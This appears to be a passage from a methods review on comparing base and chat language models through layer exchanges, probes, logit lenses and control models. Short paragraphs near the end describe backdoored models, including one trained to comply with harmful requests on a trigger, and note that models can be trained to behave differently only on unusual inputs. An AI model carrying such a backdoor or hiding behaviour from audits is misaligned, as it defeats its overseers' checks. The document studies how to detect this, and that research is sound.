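In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou exchanged MLPs between the base and chat models in five pairs while both models read the same tokens. Zhou left out the sixth pair, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, because it routes each token to a few of many small MLPs, which makes an exchange harder to interpret. Each exchange covered about 40% of the layers, in an early, middle or late window. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, the early window was layers 0 to 12, the middle one 9 to 21 and the late one 19 to 31.

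The table shows how each exchange changed the model's distance in nats to its final prediction, averaged over the last fifth of the layers.

| Exchange | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat MLPs into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base MLPs into the chat model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

In all five pairs, the base model settles later when given the chat model's late MLPs, and the chat model settles earlier when given the base model's. The effect on the base model ranges from +0.115 in Mistral 7B to +0.609 in Gemma 3 4B, and the effect on the chat model ranges from −0.142 in OLMo 2 7B to −1.015 in Qwen 3 4B.

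Any disturbance so close to the output might delay settling, so Zhou also added random changes to the late layers, matched to the real ones. These increased the distance by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real MLPs in the same test, so the size of the change can't explain the effect. But a random direction among thousands will rarely affect the few most likely next tokens, while almost any trained update might. A harder test would use late MLPs from a base model given some extra pretraining on ordinary text.

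The late window also has an advantage over the others because it contains the layers where Zhou measured the outcome. New MLPs in layers 19 to 31 directly affect the predictions decoded from the last fifth of the layers, while a change in layers 0 to 12 must first pass through more than a dozen unmodified layers. Each exchange also changes the model's final prediction, which can itself increase the distance, as in the invented example with "Paris", "The" and "Sure".

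Adding the chat model's MLPs from the middle window to the base model does almost nothing, but removing them from the chat model takes away 0.23 nats. This difference could arise because the middle layers prepare something that only the chat model's later layers use, or simply because the chat model has more distance to lose.

A later audit in the same paper weakens the result. Zhou repeated the exchanges with 600 prompts and six different windows. Putting the full late window into the base model now increased its distance by only 0.070 nats over the last fifth of the layers (interval −0.048 to 0.189). The reverse exchange still reduced the chat model's distance by 0.625 nats (0.201 to 1.076). But exchanging a window just before the late one also reduced the chat model's distance, by 0.384 nats, so there is no sharp boundary where the delay begins.

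The audit found a clearer effect within the exchanged layers, where the chat model's late MLPs added 0.365 nats to the base model's distance. Late MLPs therefore have some influence on when a model settles. The evidence that exchanging them removes the delay from a chat model is stronger than the evidence that it creates the delay in a base model.

### What the late MLPs do for Gemma's replies

A change in settling doesn't have to affect what a model writes. Zhou tested this in Gemma 3 4B by replacing the chat model's MLPs in layers 20 to 33 (the last 14 of 34) with the base model's. The hybrid then generated replies of up to 512 tokens.

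| Measure | Intact chat model | With the base model's late MLPs | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for writing like an assistant | 4.73 | 3.93 | 225 |
| Compliance with formatting requests | 57% | 41% | 68 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 52% | 48% | 60 |
| Reasoning problems | 85% | 93% | 40 |

In blind comparisons, the intact model's reply won on 94.7% of the 225 conversational prompts. Replacing the early MLPs instead left the assistant score at 4.75, so the late MLPs matter more for this model's manner as an assistant. The knowledge score fell by two questions and the reasoning score rose by three, but these differences are too small to indicate a real change.

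This is the only evidence found on which layers support formatting, and it fits the idea that a chat model adds its style late to content that the base model could also produce. But 11 fewer compliant replies out of 68 in one model is weak evidence for this. Zhou chose Gemma because its late-window effects were large, and reports that replies from the other models were noisier when the base model received chat MLPs. The case study also has no random control, so some of the damage could come from mixing the two models. And if the late layers only apply what earlier layers have prepared, removing them would disrupt the style just as much.

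### Crossing lower and upper layers

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou tests that last possibility directly. Zhou splits each model at one boundary, about 60% of the way up, and runs all four combinations of lower and upper layers. In the two mixed combinations, the upper layers receive the other model's residual stream at every position.

The test looks at the two models' first disagreement, described earlier. For each combination, the outcome is the lead of the chat model's token over the base model's token:

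Y(lower, upper) = logit of the chat model's token − logit of the base model's token

Replacing the base model's upper layers with the chat model's has one effect on top of the base model's lower layers and another on top of the chat model's:

effect on base state = Y(base, chat) − Y(base, base)

effect on chat state = Y(chat, chat) − Y(chat, base)

The interaction is the second effect minus the first:

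interaction = Y(chat, chat) − Y(chat, base) − Y(base, chat) + Y(base, base)

Three invented cases show how it behaves. In each, the base model scores its own token 1 logit above the chat model's token, and the chat model scores its own token 2 logits above the base model's.

| What post-training changed | Y(base, base) | Y(base, chat) | Y(chat, base) | Y(chat, chat) | Effect on base state | Effect on chat state | Interaction |
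|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lower layers | −1 | −1 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the upper layers | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Both, and each needs the other | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | 0 | +3 | +3 |

Researchers who looked only inside the chat model would measure an upper-layer effect of +3 in each of the last two cases, and might conclude that post-training had put the new behaviour in the upper layers. The effect on the base model's state distinguishes the two cases.

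Across five base and chat pairs, including the 32B version of Qwen2.5, the chat model's upper layers added 0.759 logits to the chat token's lead over the base token when given the base model's state, and 2.439 when given the chat model's own. These additions multiply the odds of the chat token against the base token by about 2.1 and 11.5, respectively. The interaction is the difference between the two additions, 1.680 logits (interval 1.603 to 1.757). It is positive in every pair, ranging from 1.253 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.534 in Mistral 7B.

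The difference is large enough to affect which token the model picks. Adding the chat model's upper layers moved the chat token to first place in 22.3% of cases when they ran on the base model's state, and in 51.3% when they ran on the chat model's state. Where the two models disagree, the upper layers therefore produce much of the visible shift toward the chat token, but this effect depends heavily on the changes post-training made to the lower layers.

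The interaction measures how much the two sets of changes depend on each other. Because the formula gives the same value when "lower" and "upper" are swapped, the interaction can't identify one set as the real cause.

### Whether the mixing itself explains the interaction

Each model's upper layers were trained with that model's own lower layers, so they might not process an unfamiliar state properly. Suppose mixing erased every preference, so that both mixed combinations had a lead of 0, while the base model preferred its own token by 1 (a lead of −1) and the chat model preferred its own by 3 (a lead of 3). The effect on the base state would be 0 − (−1) = 1, the effect on the chat state 3 − 0 = 3, and the interaction 2, even though the lower layers had prepared nothing for the upper ones. This is a serious alternative explanation because chat models tend to be more confident than base models.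 The average effects of 0.759 and 2.439 can't exclude it by themselves. Publishing the average lead in all four combinations would help to test it.

Several of Zhou's checks count against this explanation. In one, randomly shuffling the numbers in a change and flipping their signs, which preserves the change's size, produced an effect only 0.31 times as large. Rotating one model's vectors to align as closely as possible with the other's only moved the interaction from 1.609 to 1.615, so a general shift of coordinates isn't responsible. The interaction was also about 1.5 logits when the models read text that either of them had written in the usual way.

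The choice of output head makes little difference either. The main analysis passes all four combinations through the chat model's final normalization and unembedding. Using the base model's instead changes the interaction from 1.680 to 1.704.

Moving the boundary changes the interaction gradually:

| Where the upper layers begin | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| 40% of depth | 1.667 |
| 50% | 1.795 |
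| 60% | 1.692 |
| 70% | 1.418 |
| 80% | 1.146 |
| 90% | 0.843 |
| Last layer only | 0.340 |

All five pairs have a positive interaction at every boundary. The interaction declines as the boundary moves up, as expected, because fewer upper layers remain that could depend on the lower ones. In the first row, where the boundary is at 40% of the network's depth, the interaction is 1.667. Post-training must therefore have changed something below that boundary that affects the final choice of token, even if a logit lens shows no trace of it at that depth.

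### A late change that doesn't need the earlier ones

The strongest evidence that mixing alone doesn't create an interaction comes from OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on maths problems, which shows no interaction. On maths prompts, its upper layers raised the lead of its own token by 3.430 logits when given the base model's state and by 3.275 when given its own. The interaction is −0.154, with an interval that includes zero. OpenMath2's upper layers learned a great deal from the maths training, and what they learned works just as well on lower layers that never had it.

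Zhou also tested other descendants of the same base model on a shared set of 1,400 prompts. Meta's own chat version had an interaction of 1.570. For Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe, the interaction was 0.458 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.732 after preference training and 2.202 at the end of reinforcement learning. These increases don't measure what each stage contributed, because each checkpoint disagrees with the base model at different places.

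To test whether any further training could have produced these values, Zhou further trained one copy of the base model on code and another on biomedical text. Both copies improved by nearly 5% at predicting text in their subject, but their interactions on the shared prompts were almost zero (−0.002 and +0.018). On biomedical prompts, the biomedical copy's interaction rose to 0.283. These training runs were small compared with a commercial chat model's, which limits what they can rule out.

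A more controlled experiment kept the replies in the training data the same and changed only how the prompt asked for them. Zhou trained copies of Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short problems in plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. Some copies learned to respond to ordinary instructions, and others to meaningless codes such as "DAX", which the base model had never seen. Both groups followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

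The interaction was higher in the copies trained on codes, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3 and 4.18 in Llama, and the difference was positive in all six pairs of runs. A plausible reason is that the lower layers had to learn what each code meant, whereas the base model's lower layers could already interpret "answer in JSON". In Llama, five of the six individual interactions were negative, so the experiment shows only that the type of request shifts the dependence. Still, two models can write the same JSON for the same problems and divide the computation between their layers differently, and this difference can't be seen in the text they produce.

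### Finding the layers whose weights matter

A researcher can also use the four combinations to locate the changed weights, by moving the boundary up one step at a time and noting where the behaviour switches. Laubrock (2026) did this in the preprint *Represented but misread* for judgments of whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true.

The results are in d′, which measures how well a model's preference for "True" over "False" separates true statements from false ones. Zero is chance, and a negative value means that the model prefers "True" more strongly for false statements than for true ones. The base version of Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model with 32 layers, scored −0.87 on 300 pairs of negated statements. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 4.15, the maximum possible with 300 pairs.

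| Lower layers exchanged | Base model's lower layers under fine-tuned upper layers | Fine-tuned lower layers under the base model's upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 4.15 | 1.21 |
| First 12 | 1.33 | 4.15 |

When the first 16 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model, the score was −0.94, no better than the base model's own. When the first 12 layers came from the fine-tuned model and the other 20 from the base model, which had been getting these questions backwards, the score was perfect. The base model's upper layers could use the corrected information without fine-tuning. Most of the training that fixed the answer is in layers 9 to 16, even though the answer comes out at the top of the network.

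Supervised fine-tuning also affected judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and the weights that mattered there were in even earlier layers. On summaries of textbook chapters, Apertus's score fell from 0.43 to −0.04 after fine-tuning. Replacing the fine-tuned model's first eight layers with the base model's raised the score to 0.59. Replacing the base model's first eight layers with the fine-tuned model's lowered the base model's score to −0.50.

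Both hybrids fall outside the range between the two original models, which suggests that combining the layers has effects of its own. As a check, Laubrock tested the same combinations on general factual statements, which the base and fine-tuned models judged about equally well. Those hybrids stayed within or close to the original range, so combining layers doesn't disturb every judgment. But the factual scores were far above chance, where small disturbances matter less. A fairer control would use a task that both models do badly.

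Laubrock then exchanged the models' vectors at selected positions instead of exchanging whole sets of layers. From about the middle of Apertus onward, inserting the other model's vectors at the text being judged changed nothing, while inserting them at the question and answer cue that follow the text transferred most or all of the difference. This shows where the difference is at that depth. But those later positions have already received information from the text in lower layers, so the computation that produced the difference could have taken place in those layers or at other positions.

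### Information that no single word expresses

The truth judgments also show how much a decoded token can leave out. In the Apertus base model, a linear classifier perfectly separated true from false negated statements at the same position where the model gave its inverted answers. The correct information was present but unused in the output, although the most probable word there would suggest that the model had misunderstood the negation. Similarly, classifiers detect harmful requests in layers where the logit lens returns meaningless tokens.

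Some behaviours have no single word that the logit lens can track. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to take a negative view of one public figure, they had to track a dozen words, including "reckless", "broken" and "promises". Their backdoor for complying with harmful requests was even harder to track because the replies had no vocabulary in common, so they tracked the refusal words that the backdoor removed. Comparing base and chat models is difficult in the same way for qualities like caution or patience, which a reply can have without using any particular token.

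A classifier avoids the vocabulary but has the opposite risk of detecting information that the model never uses. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested this with addition, using classifiers to detect whether a 1 carries over into a given column. At the end of the prompt, classifiers detected the carry with 74% accuracy in a 7B Olmo 3 chat model, against 57% for always guessing the more common case. Accuracy was 71% for the earlier checkpoint from the end of supervised fine-tuning.

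Dalton then moved the vectors along the classifier's direction, toward the opposite carry. This had essentially no effect. Compared with moving them equally far in random directions, it changed the preference for the corresponding answer by 0.004 nats in the earlier checkpoint and −0.002 in the final one. Dalton also copied in vectors from a problem with the opposite carry, but in 64 tests the model never gave the answer that the new carry would require. The carry may be spread over more positions and layers than the tests covered, but the classifier's success doesn't show that it found something that controls the answer.

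The same study has a useful control for mixing two models. Dalton moved vectors from one checkpoint into the other and compared the result with moving in vectors from the same source checkpoint for the original, unaltered problem. Any confusion caused by the foreign vectors affects both cases and cancels out. The remaining effect hardly depended on which checkpoints supplied the lower and upper layers, with an interaction of −0.025 nats (−0.084 to 0.030) at layer 27. The experiment used only 15 pairs of problems and two post-trained checkpoints, so it provides little evidence about base models, but the control would suit a base and chat pair equally well.

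Every readout also depends on the text the researcher chose. Developers can train a model to match its base model on ordinary inputs but behave differently on others, so finding no difference on ordinary text shows only that the models agree on that kind of text.

### Why a comparison needs a control model

A base model and its chat version differ in everything that post-training changed. If "sorry" shows up in the chat model's middle layers, the cause might be training on refusals, on harmful prompts, on the chat template or on conversations in general. The base model has had none of this training, so comparing the two models can't separate their effects.

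Petrowitsch and colleagues dealt with this by training a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal reply. The control worked as intended for a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, since whale words ranked high in the backdoored model's readouts but not in the control's.

Refusal words ranked high when the researchers compared the model containing the harmful-compliance backdoor with its base model. In the version they trained with LoRA, those words ranked just as high for the control, which had learned to refuse whether or not the trigger was present. The readout had therefore detected that fine-tuning involved refusals, not that the model had a backdoor. Without the control, the high rankings would have looked like a successful detection.

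Laubrock used controls to separate what a model learns about a task from what it learns about the format. All versions started from the OLMo 2 7B base model and were trained on the same 20,000 conversations. Some were also trained on about 2,000 examples of classifying news articles as written by a person or an AI, with correct labels in one set and random labels in another. Another version was trained to sort the same articles by topic.

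On newspaper texts from a different source, the version trained on correct labels scored 2.18. The version trained on random labels scored −0.06 and the one trained on the topic task scored −0.19, so practice with the question or with judging articles doesn't explain the improvement. The random-label version was still a useful control because it had learned to reply with one of the two expected words. Comparing only against the base model would have mixed that habit with the ability to judge. On short chat messages, the version trained on correct labels scored −0.58, which is worse than chance. The signs of AI writing in news stories apparently don't apply to messages to friends, so even a well-controlled result may not carry over to other kinds of text.

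An equivalent test for refusals would train two copies of a base model on the same prompts, with the same template and number of steps. One copy would learn to refuse the harmful requests, and the other to give a neutral reply to them, such as naming the subject of the request. If "sorry" then appeared in the middle layers of the first copy only, the template and the prompts couldn't be responsible.

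Small runs like these may not reproduce what happened in a released chat model. Laubrock's version trained on only the 20,000 conversations gave about the same authorship judgments as the base model, whereas the developers' own supervised fine-tuning on some 940,000 conversations had lowered the scores on newspaper and textbook texts to about −0.5. A control can show that a type of training can cause a difference, but showing that it did so in a particular chat model would require adding or removing that part of the original training data.

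### A checklist for comparing two models

| Possible error | Check |
|---|---|
| Treating the layer where a difference becomes readable as its cause | Exchange lower and upper layers at several boundaries, in both directions |
| Treating an effect of the upper layers as self-contained | Measure it on the base model's state as well as the chat model's |
| Mistaking damage from mixing two models for something post-training taught | Report all four combinations, add random changes of the same size, and include a task that both models do equally well or badly |
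| Attributing a difference in the unembedding to the layers | Use one model's normalization and unembedding throughout, then repeat with the other's |
| Reading a shift in coordinates as a missing prediction | Compare raw, tuned and borrowed lenses |
| Concluding from the decoded tokens that information is absent | Train a classifier on the vectors, with matched prompts |
| Concluding from a classifier that the model uses the information | Move the vectors along the classifier's direction and along random ones, and compare the outputs |
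| Attributing to post-training what any further training would do | Give a copy of the base model extra pretraining on ordinary text |
| Attributing to a behaviour what comes from the prompts or template | Train a control on the same prompts with different replies |
| Extending a result to text that nobody tested | Include prompts that call for the behaviour, and replay text from both models |
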